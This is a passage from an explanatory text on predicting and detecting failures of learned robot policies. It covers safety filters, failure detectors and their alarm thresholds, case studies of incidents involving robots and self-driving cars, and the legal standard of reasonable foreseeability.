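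A correct proof can also rest on a wrong description of the room. Suppose a person steps out 0.6 m in front of the robot. The filter calculates that h is 0.15, which means the robot can stop in time. But if the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective as usual, the robot needs 0.5 m to stop once they act. It rolls 0.2 m before then, which leaves 0.4 m, so it hits the person at about 0.45 m/s, above the 0.40 m/s limit for the chest.

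The formula also treats the obstacle as stationary, so the engineers would have to include the toddler's top speed if the obstacle is a running toddler. If a sensor misses a glass door, the filter treats the space as empty. The filter also only prevents collisions, so it would not stop the robot from putting the hamster in the toy box.

### Warnings from the policy's own signals

Many failures have no simple formula for h. For example, it is hard to define "the gripper is about to miss a cup" in terms of joint angles and distances. Researchers therefore look for signs in the policy itself that a run is going wrong.

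*SAFE* (Scalable Failure Estimation, 2025) estimates failure from the policy's *hidden state*, the long list of numbers in its final layer just before it outputs a movement. It found that when a policy was failing, its hidden states were similar even across different tasks. In one simulated run, the hidden states looked normal until the robot dropped a pot halfway through, then moved into the same region as those from other failed runs.

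The detector is a small extra network with one or two layers. Engineers train it on complete runs, labelled only as successes or failures. At each step it computes a score from the hidden state. One version adds up the scores so far, while another has a memory and gives a single score between 0 and 1. The better version gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time on simulated tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 50% by chance.

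The labels are rather crude, because they mark every step of a failed run as a failure, including the good steps before anything went wrong. Two later detectors deal with this differently. Podolinsky and colleagues mark the moment of failure and train only on the steps up to it, so their detector learns what comes before a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) don't mark that moment. They train their detector to give each failed run a higher peak score than successful runs. They then treat the sharpest jump in a failed run's score as the start of the failure, and train the detector to score the steps after it higher than those before.

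The detector in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the movements that the policy outputs, not its hidden states, so it also works when the maker keeps the network secret. It calculates two numbers for each chunk.

The first measures whether the policy keeps to its plan. Many policies carry out only the first part of a chunk before taking a new picture and planning again, so the old and new plans overlap. Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm over the next three steps, and the new one puts it at 10, 12 and 15 cm. The differences are 0, 1 and 3, and the average of their squares is about 3.3. If this number stays high, the policy keeps changing its plan.

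The second number is the overall size of the commanded movements, because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small network with a memory combines the two numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task. The network adds about 3 milliseconds per chunk.

A policy can also stick to a bad plan. If it reaches smoothly for the wrong object, its successive plans may agree perfectly. Seligmann and colleagues therefore measure both how much successive plans disagree and how unusual the hidden state is compared with the training data, and raise an alarm if either measure exceeds its threshold. In tests on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy, each check did well on some tasks and worse on others, while the combination did well on nearly all of them. The combined method needs no recordings of failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect.

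### Setting the alarm threshold

A score needs a threshold above which the alarm sounds. *Conformal prediction* sets one from past runs without assuming anything about the shape of the scores:

1. Run the robot until there are n successful runs that the detector was not trained on.
2. Record the highest score that each of these runs reached, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α.
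4. Set the threshold at the k-th score in the list, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 successful runs and a rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. A new successful run is equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth, so it has a 10% chance of landing above the 90th score and setting off a false alarm. *SAFE* varies the threshold over the course of a run, because even successful runs tend to score higher at some stages than at others.

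The method needs enough successful runs to set each threshold, and Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 per threshold on their real robot arm. With 13 runs, no threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 14, or about 7%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it while missing every failure. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore test candidate thresholds against two requirements, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. The procedure returns no threshold if the data don't support one that meets both. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 repetitions for most of the limits they tried. When it does, a maker at least learns before release that the detector isn't good enough.

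Even a detector that meets its target can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 53% of failures and gives false alarms in 9.3% of successful runs, as theirs did on average in one simulated test on familiar tasks. If the tidying robot fails at 1% of its tasks, then over 10,000 tasks the detector catches 53 of the 100 failures and gives false alarms in 921 of the 9,900 successes. Only about one alarm in 18 is correct. In the simulated test, most alarms were correct because more than half of all runs failed. As the robot gets better at its job, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

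### What the alarms achieve on real robots

Park and colleagues report the best results on a real robot. They tested a small xArm on two sets of tasks and averaged the share of failures that set off the detector's alarm and the share of successes that did not. On tasks the detector had not been trained on, this average was 91% for one set and 97% for the other.

Huang and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained their detector and set its threshold entirely in simulation, with a different robot, and then applied it to recordings of a Unitree humanoid picking up a pear and a milk carton. It judged 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE and 1 for a simpler check on the policy's plans. It was still wrong on more than half the runs, which is too often for an alarm to be reliable.

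Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it sounds at or before the moment of failure. They score detectors from 0 to 100, where 100 means catching every failure in time without false alarms, and random alarms would score at most 20. With a Kinova arm and a task left out of training, their detector scored 26 and SAFE scored 25. These scores are uncertain because so few runs were available for setting thresholds, but they suggest that much of the detectors' success in other tests comes from flagging failures that have already happened.

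The two groups also disagree about which detector is better. Huang and colleagues found that their detector beat SAFE on new tasks, while Podolinsky and colleagues found that SAFE easily beat Huang's detector. Each group's own detector came out ahead overall in its paper. A maker choosing between them would have to test both on its own robot.

A general-purpose vision-language model could monitor the scene rather than the policy. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, each with seven to eight billion weights, on labelling 34,912 moments from recordings of robots moving among people and obstacles as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.4%, only slightly above the 71.6% that labelling every moment "safe" would have achieved. No configuration correctly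 labelled more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments.

That is less serious than it sounds, because the "potentially unsafe" label was meant to provide the warning. The most accurate model recognised about half of those moments when it also had data on the robot's movement and the distance to obstacles. Larger models may do better, but they also have to be fast. Park and colleagues found that one model with eight billion weights took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while their own detector took a thousandth of a second. At top speed, the tidying robot would travel 2.3 m before the larger model produced an answer.

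### When the home differs from the calibration runs

Conformal prediction assumes that a new run's score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores of earlier runs. This assumption, called *exchangeability*, fails under a distribution shift. In a cluttered room, for example, the robot's hidden states may differ from those in the tidy test room even when it is doing well. If this raises the scores of successful runs, more of them cross the threshold, and the false-alarm rate rises above the one the maker chose.

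Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect on simulated tasks. The table gives their detector's results when they set its threshold using the four steps above.

| Chosen false-alarm rate | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
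| 30% | 29% | 83% | 57% | 77% |

On familiar tasks, the average false-alarm rate is close to the chosen rate. On new tasks, it is up to twice as high, and the detector catches fewer failures in time. Thresholds that had passed the stricter test with two requirements were more reliable. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, seven repetitions produced such a threshold, and five of the seven thresholds kept false alarms within the limit on new tasks.

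Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *SAFECAST*. They rerun the robot with changes to the scene or the instruction, such as stray objects, a different background or a reworded request. They use these runs both to train a detector like SAFE and to set its threshold. A successful run in a cluttered room then counts as normal, so clutter alone is less likely to set off the alarm.

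On a real Franka arm, this made the scores better at separating failures from successes. Training the detector in simulation, where runs are easy to collect, and setting its threshold with a smaller number of real runs also helped. The remedy works only for changes that somebody thought to include, and Rajaprakash and colleagues say that it does not restore the formal guarantee.

The improved detector, SAFECAST, was still weak with one of the two policies tested on the real arm. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures that the alarm catches, was 0.54, compared with 0.41 for SAFE. An alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73, because most of the runs failed. With the other policy, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and the constant alarm would have scored 0.77.

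### What the robot should do when an alarm sounds

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something better to do than continue. It can stop, go back a step and try again, or ask a person to take over. Podolinsky and colleagues also had their detector predict the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, so that the response could fit the problem. On new simulated tasks, its top prediction was right 26% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Its top three included the correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 43% for guessing. The team suggests preparing for the most dangerous of the three.

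In one demonstration, a real robot arm was about to miss a toy mushroom. The alarm paused the policy, another program moved the gripper towards the mushroom, and the policy then resumed and picked up the toy. Such examples show that a correction can work, but not how often it does.

Pausing seems the obvious response to any doubt, but it isn't always safe. A robot that balances on two legs may fall if its motors stop, and even the tidying robot can make things worse by freezing at the wrong moment. Its makers need to choose a response for each situation in advance:

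- If the robot is rolling across an open floor, it can brake and wait.
- If it is holding a glass, it should keep its grip and lower the glass onto a clear surface. Cutting the power might drop it.
- If its arm is pressing somebody against a wall, locking the joints would keep up the pressure. The arm should yield or move back along the path it came by.
- If it is in a doorway that people may need in an emergency, it should first move out of the way.

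If the alarm has just cast doubt on a learned policy, a simple program should carry out these responses instead, because it is easier to test. The safety filter should stay active while the program runs. The responses also need to cause little disruption. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, a robot that does ten tasks a day would interrupt itself needlessly about once a day. An owner may put up with a short pause, but will probably switch the alarm off if every false alarm leads to a phone call.

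### How many seconds of warning there are

Farooq and colleagues define the minimum useful warning as the robot's reaction time plus its braking time plus a margin. The tidying robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to stop from top speed, so with a margin of 0.3 seconds it needs one second of warning. A correct warning that arrives half a second before a collision is too late to prevent it.

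Detectors for learned policies haven't been shown to give that second reliably. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as timely even if it sounds at the moment of failure, when no time is left. They checked how the results would change if the failure had come one or two seconds later, but finding out how often the robot would have had time to react would require moving the failure time earlier. Their real runs were also short. More than half of the failures were missed grasps, which happened on average 4.7 seconds after the start, so the average warning for those failures could not have been more than about five seconds.

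The evidence supports an exact forecast of the commands for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the length of a chunk. A reachable-set calculation can cover a few seconds if the controller is small and the room is well described. Alarms sometimes sound seconds before a failure, but many failures come without warning.

A maker can set the robot's speed according to how far ahead its movements are planned. If a chunk lasts 0.4 seconds and the robot needs 0.2 seconds to react, 0.2 seconds remain for braking, enough to stop from 0.4 m/s. At that speed, a program that checks each new chunk can stop the robot before it reaches a dangerous movement at the end of the chunk. With chunks of 0.12 seconds, the robot would finish the whole chunk before the brakes began to act.

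## Deployed robots that surprised people

After an accident, investigators can check what people might have predicted by asking which part of the robot came from training, who was surprised, and what information would have prevented the surprise.

An event counts as foreseeable at one of the four levels if someone with the design documents and ordinary knowledge of the place could have predicted that kind of event, even without knowing when it would happen or to whom. This standard is generous, and people tend to overestimate how obvious an event was once they know it happened. Meeting the standard therefore shows only that the information needed to predict the event existed.

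### A vacuum cleaner and a sleeping woman

In early 2015, a woman in South Korea was sleeping on a mat on the floor when her robot vacuum sucked in her hair, and paramedics had to help her. Smart and colleagues presume that the robot did not sense the hair as an obstacle, so its software did not steer round it. The woman may have assumed that the robot would avoid her. The designers may never have considered the situation, since sleeping on floor mats is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas.

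Learning probably played no part in the incident. Household robot vacuums of that time mostly followed handwritten rules, such as turning away when the bumper touched something, and hair is too soft to trigger a bumper.

An engineer could have predicted the accident from the robot's design and purpose, knowing only that some people sleep on the floor, which an engineer in Seoul would have known. The robot had a suction inlet at floor level and was built to pick up hair, and such a machine can't be expected to distinguish loose hair from hair that is still attached to somebody. A brush that stops when it meets resistance would have limited the harm without the robot having to recognise a person.

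### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

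| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detects her, and the label changes to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is likely and starts a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
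| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was about 110 m away when its radar first detected her. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it from 44 mph in about 28 m.

Two design decisions wasted that room. Whenever the software relabelled an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

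Uber's engineers had also added the one-second wait deliberately, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the car had braked hard at the start of that second, it would still have hit her, but at roughly 15 mph instead of 39. After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

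The part that recognised objects was probably a learned network, as in other self-driving cars. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels it produced, but engineers know that such labels can change from moment to moment, especially for something unusual like a person walking beside a bicycle in the dark. The rule about earlier positions made these changes dangerous. The situation was also known to be common, since about three quarters of pedestrian deaths on American roads happen away from intersections.

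Uber relied on the operator to deal with whatever the software missed. She had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor supervision of its operators contributed. People find it hard to keep watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency. Improving the software can make this worse, because the operator then has even less to do. Predicting how a supervised robot will perform therefore also requires predicting how its supervisor will behave.

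Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched this off while driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that the braking system would have prevented the collision in 17 of them.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A driverless Cruise robotaxi moved after a collision when it should have stayed still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the lights, throwing her into the path of the robotaxi, which was in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but ran into her and stopped. It then drove about 6 m towards the side of the road, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

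The engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, reported in January 2024 that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision. The car was designed to pull out of the way of traffic after a minor collision, so it did. One of its cameras still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. The car eventually stopped because the software mistook its slipping wheels for a vehicle fault.

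The car probably used learned networks to recognise people and objects, while engineers had chosen pulling over as its response. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in the road can cause another crash. It is dangerous if the car no longer detects a person who was in front of it a moment earlier.

Road testing would probably not have revealed this problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%.

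Someone working from the design had a better chance of predicting this. They could have asked what might be under or against the car when it started to pull over, and a person is an obvious answer. As a remedy, Cruise changed 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after this kind of collision.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Passing a stopped school bus is a much more common mistake. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, somebody filmed a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta driving round the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo said the car was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and could not see the lights or the stop arm from there. A human driver in the same position might have worked out from the bus and the children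 that the lights were probably on.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025. The Austin school district, whose school buses carry cameras, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars in about the first three months of the school year. Five of these happened after Waymo had told the district about software updates meant to solve the problem. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to update their software. More violations followed, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

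It isn't clear how much of this was due to learning. The learned network that reads the bus's lights may misread them, or it may read them correctly and the car may still move off too soon. A person can also be at fault. In January 2026, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, a car sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

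Before the first reports, an outsider had little reason to single out school buses from the many things a robotaxi might handle badly. After 19 violations in 13 weeks, the chance of at least one more in the following week was about 77% if the rate stayed the same. The software updates were supposed to lower that rate, so the useful forecast was whether they would work. Five violations after an update strongly suggested that they had not worked.

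Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. An officer in the school district's police told reporters that 98% of drivers who got one ticket did not get another, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses. The comparison is a little unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, but the difference is real because cars with the same software share the same weaknesses. Waymo's injury record was much better than human drivers' throughout this period, so a good overall record can hide a particular recurring mistake.

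### When many cars follow the same rule

Some problems appear only when many robots run the same software in the same place. In the summer of 2024, people living beside a car park in San Francisco complained that Waymo's empty cars were honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. The company had given its cars a rule to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. This worked well in traffic, but in the car park the other vehicles were mostly Waymo cars looking for a space. Waymo admitted it had not expected the rule to apply so often there, and changed the software.

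A small test would not have revealed the problem, because the number of pairs of cars that can get too close grows much faster than the number of cars. Going from two cars to 20 raises the number of pairs from one to 190 (20 × 19 ÷ 2). Learning probably played no part, and each car did what its designers had programmed it to do.

A more serious case followed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. The cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and Waymo reported that they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to continue. So many requests arrived at once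 that the responses were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

If the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, no car waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this delay, because the answer would have come within seconds.

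An engineer could have foreseen the queue of help requests from Waymo's own procedure. Asking for help is safe for a single car only while help is available, and a city-wide power cut makes every car need it at once. The exact length of the queue would have been harder to predict, since stalled cars hold up others and may prompt more requests. The confirmation requests were a sensible precaution when Waymo introduced them with a smaller fleet, but the same rule became a problem as the fleet grew.

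### The humanoid that kicked a child

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reproduces a widely shared copy of the video titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child".

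The robot was probably following a stored routine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies it as a likely Unitree G1, a humanoid popular with show operators, but treats the exact cause of the kick as unknown. *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China*, by da Costa, calls the routine "pre-scripted" without giving a source. The parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state broadcaster. Both accounts can be true, because an operator can press a button on a remote control to start a stored movement that the robot then performs by itself.

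Other shows worked this way. In March 2026, a humanoid's leg hit a boy during a martial-arts sequence in a shopping centre in Linyi, in eastern China. The company that had rented out the robot said the robot could not stop a movement in time once it had received the command, according to *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article on who is responsible for safety at robot shows. Such routines have also become easy to make. Dell's *Teaching a Robot to Dance* describes a beginner who built a free collection of dance and karate moves for the G1, with software that can turn a smartphone video of a person dancing into robot movements.

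Learning may still have contributed. Unitree's sales brochure, *G1* (2025), describes the robot as driven by imitation and reinforcement learning. In such robots, a learned policy typically keeps the body balanced while it follows a recorded movement. If the Urumqi robot worked this way, the learned policy did its job, since the robot completed a spinning kick without falling. More training might have made the kick more accurate, but it would not have made it safer for the boy.

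Nobody has established whether the robot was sensing people. The G1 carries a depth camera and a laser scanner, but a stored routine uses them only if its program checks their readings. The robot evidently did not stop for the boy. In an earlier case in Shaanxi province, a dancing humanoid failed to detect a child, hit the child in the face and carried on dancing, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), although this is a machine-written summary of news reports. Even a robot programmed to detect people may miss them at a show. Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed by 胡, said that children run about suddenly and crowds block the sensors, so operators cannot rely on the robot to avoid people.

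The best-documented case of this kind happened on 12 November 2025, when a nursery class visited a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth, and she eventually lost four milk teeth. Her mother, who studied the museum's camera footage, told 紫牛新闻 that the robot approached under a worker's control, took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun, while her daughter stood still (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the robot was rehearsing and the show had not yet opened to the public.

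The safe distance can be calculated from the robot's dimensions and its routine. Suppose a robot is 1.3 m tall and has legs 0.6 m long. If the routine includes two steps of 0.3 m towards the audience, the foot can reach 1.2 m from where the robot started. If the robot falls over after those steps, its head can land 1.9 m away. The robot may also drift during the routine, so a barrier at 3 m would be reasonable. The barrier has to be solid, because at Linyi children climbed over a cordon even though staff had repeatedly told people to keep back.

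The news magazine 中国新闻周刊 reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), an article on accidents at robot shows, that in Urumqi there was no solid barrier and many children were standing close to the robot. A manager at another amusement park told the magazine that anybody who can afford a robot can enter the business. His park forbids large, fast movements when robots interact with children, and clears the area before any large movement in a show. He said that there is no common standard and that such precautions are voluntary.

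A stored routine is a rare case in which people can predict a robot's exact motion well in advance. Anyone who has watched the rehearsal knows that the kick comes, say, 40 seconds after the start. But the boy didn't know it was coming, and the operator didn't know where the boy would be standing. An emergency stop would have given little protection, because a spinning kick lasts about a second and the operator needs part of that time to notice the danger. Cutting the power might also have dropped the robot onto the boy.

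Robots can also hurt people without touching them, and no limit on force or speed applies to that kind of harm. TVB News reported that Hong Kong lawmakers discussed a case in Macau in which a robot startled an elderly woman so badly that she went to hospital.

### Surprises without learning

These cases suggest that robots often surprise people for reasons other than learning, but a handful of accidents can't show how common this is. A better source is the log of Sentry, an underwater robot that scientists use to survey the deep sea. Sentry follows planned survey lines and doesn't use a learned policy to decide what to do. Its operators write a report on every dive. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 dives, which covered about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 km.

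| Result | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
| Something departed from the plan, but Sentry completed its mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| The mission failed and ended early | 24 | 5.4% |

At least one departure from the plan occurred on 192 dives, or 43%. There was one affected dive for every 28 hours of operation and one failed mission for every 225 hours.

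Thierauf and Scheutz sort the causes into hardware, software, the surroundings and human error, and no single group accounts for most of the failures. On one dive, a methane sensor on the outside of Sentry caused so much uneven drag that the robot drifted off its lines at speeds above 0.6 m/s. Other dives went wrong because duplicate programs kept sensor readings from reaching the navigation system, or because people had entered survey points that did not match the sites the scientists wanted to study.

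The figure of 43% overstates how often the operators were surprised. It includes every departure from the plan, even changes for bad weather, which may have been in the forecast. The classification is also rough, because the two language models that read the reports fully agreed on only 264 of 387 detailed classifications. The researchers settled the other 123 by hand. Even if only half of the affected dives involved a surprise, that would still be more than one dive in five.

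A household tidying robot may well have fewer hardware faults than a deep-sea robot, which works under enormous pressure. But it can still have a loose cable, a crashed program or an owner who sets it up wrongly, and its learned policy adds its own mistakes. An investigator who assumes the policy is to blame because it is the hardest part to understand will often be wrong.

The number of departures from a dive plan is easier to forecast than their causes, as with a fleet's daily failures. An expedition leader planning 20 similar dives can expect about nine to depart from the plan, and can bring spare parts and allow extra days without knowing what will break.

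### Which incidents become news

Sentry's operators report every dive, including the dull ones. Newspapers leave out dull incidents, so the publicised ones are a biased sample. A video of a kick attracts millions of viewers, but hardly anyone hears about a robot that puts the wrong cup in a cupboard.

Suppose robots kick 10 people and drop 10,000 cups in a year. If half of the kicks become news but only one in 1,000 dropped cups does, readers see 5 stories about kicks and 10 about cups. A third of the stories are about kicks, although kicks make up only 0.1% of the events. Readers cannot work out the real proportions from the stories unless they know how likely each kind of event is to be reported.

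Some of the stories are false. One video seemed to show a G1 losing control and attacking people in China. 新黄河's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026) reports that a marketing team in Indonesia later admitted staging it. Real accidents can take months to become widely known. The Xiangyang kick happened in November 2025 but drew wide attention only in August 2026, after the family and the companies had failed to agree on compensation. Show operators who followed the news in June 2026 could not have learned from it.

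Spectacle also affects which failures people see. In August 2026, a widely shared video showed a humanoid sprinting past the finish line at a practice run in Beijing, hitting a padded wall and falling over in a shower of sparks. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm the video, but describes another in which a new Unitree robot also failed to stop in time. A robot that runs at 10 m/s and slows by 3 m/s every second needs about 17 m to stop, so the organisers could easily have predicted the crash by comparing this distance with the length of the track beyond the line. A failure that is less funny and harder to predict may never reach the public.

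This section is also biased towards incidents with good records. Regulators and professional investigators examine car crashes on American roads, so the last seconds before those crashes are known to a tenth of a second. Nobody has published a comparably detailed record for the Urumqi robot.

### What people could have foreseen

The table applies the four levels to the seven main cases. "Too broad" means the machine's physical limits allowed not only the event but nearly every other kind of accident, so they were little help in predicting it.

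| Case | Part that came from training | Body | Outcome | Frequency | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum and hair, 2015 | Probably none | Yes | Yes | No data | No |
| Uber, 2018 | Probably recognition | Too broad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Probably recognition | Too broad | Yes | No, too rare | No |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Unclear | Too broad | Partly | Yes, after the first reports | No |
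| Waymo car park, 2024 | Probably none | Too broad | Yes | Yes, with a full car park | No |
| Waymo power cut, 2025 | Probably not the main cause | Too broad | Yes | Partly | No |
| Humanoid kick, 2026 | Probably balance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the routine was stored |

The outcome level was the most useful. In five of the seven cases, the harm or nuisance followed from a response that people had chosen: waiting a second before braking, pulling over after a collision, honking at a reversing car, asking for confirmation, and kicking on command. Each response made sense in the situation its designers had in mind, but the robot used it in a different one. Someone who had considered the response in that other situation could have predicted the result without knowing anything about a neural network's weights.

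Body-level forecasts worked for the vacuum and the humanoid, because people could have kept the vacuum away from sleepers and the humanoid away from spectators. They are less useful for cars, which have to move fast near people. The robots' exact motion was almost never predictable, but this hardly mattered. Knowing the Cruise car's precise path in advance would have been less useful than knowing that it might move at all.

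It is harder to identify the situation that makes a response dangerous before an accident than after it. Suppose a car has 50 such responses and engineers can list 200 situations. One person could review all 10,000 combinations in about ten months, at ten minutes each. But the Cruise accident required two unusual things at once, a person under the car and a collision that the software had misclassified. Pairing the 200 situations gives 19,900 pairs, and checking each pair against all 50 responses means reviewing about a million combinations, which would take one person more than 80 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to review first, and the Uber and Cruise cases suggest starting with any response that moves the machine or delays its brakes while the software cannot reliably identify what is in front of it.

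## Deciding afterwards what should have been foreseen

Suppose an owner tells the tidying robot to clear the living-room floor before supper. A three-year-old has fallen asleep there under a blanket. The robot treats the blanket as laundry, grips a corner and drives off. The blanket is wrapped round the child's arm, so the robot drags her half a metre until her head hits a table leg, and she needs stitches.

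Although nobody predicted this accident, a court deciding whether the manufacturer was careless will ask whether a sensible person in its position would have expected harm of this general kind. Lawyers call this *reasonable foreseeability*. The details differ between countries, but the idea is central to the law of negligence in Britain and the United States.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

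In 1958, workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were exploring it when a lamp fell into the hole and exploded, and one of them fell in and was severely burned. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that it made no difference that the workers could not have foreseen the explosion, because they should have foreseen that a child might get burned by a lamp.

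Soon afterwards, an English court judged foreseeability differently in *Doughty v Turner* (1964). A worker had knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. People could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the court treated an eruption as a separate kind of danger, so the employer did not have to pay.

Whether a court finds that a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it describes the harm. Any maker could foresee "the robot hurts somebody", but nobody could foresee "the robot pulls a blue blanket off a sleeping three-year-old". A description is useful if it would have pointed the maker to a precaution. "The robot moves something that is attached to a person" is specific enough, because a maker could work out from it that the robot should let go when an object resists.

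At that level of detail, engineers could have predicted the accident from the robot's body and the outcome it was trained to produce. Its arm can grip cloth, and its wheels can pull hard enough to drag a small child. A robot trained to remove cloth from the floor will tend to do so even when somebody is underneath. The court doesn't need to know whether engineers could have predicted the robot's exact motion, such as which corner of the blanket it would grip.

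Frequency matters when the court decides how much the maker should have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a maker is at fault for leaving out a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a sensor that makes the gripper let go costs €10 per robot and would prevent an average loss of €30,000. If one robot in 2,000 would otherwise injure somebody this way during its working life, the expected loss is €30,000 ÷ 2,000 = €15 per robot, and the maker should have fitted the sensor. If only one robot in 10,000 would do so, the expected loss is €3, and the maker is not at fault for leaving the sensor out, even if it foresaw the harm. Courts rarely have such exact figures, and many people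 would object to putting a price on a child's injury.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that learning machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. The argument has five premises:

1. A person is responsible only for what that person controls. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between different actions.
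2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what it will do in normal use. This gives the operator control and, with it, responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, under the influence of surroundings that the manufacturer does not control. Nobody can write such a manual for it.
4. People often cannot supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has better information than they do.
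5. Society cannot do without such machines, since simpler programs cannot handle jobs such as exploring planets or controlling traffic.

If nobody has enough control over a robot's behaviour, it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for it, which leaves a responsibility gap. In one of Matthias's examples, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, then runs into a small child.

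The example counts against the argument. Matthias worked out in advance that a robot rewarded for saving power might start to gallop, and Sony's engineers could have done the same. They could also have capped the robot's speed without knowing which gaits it would learn.

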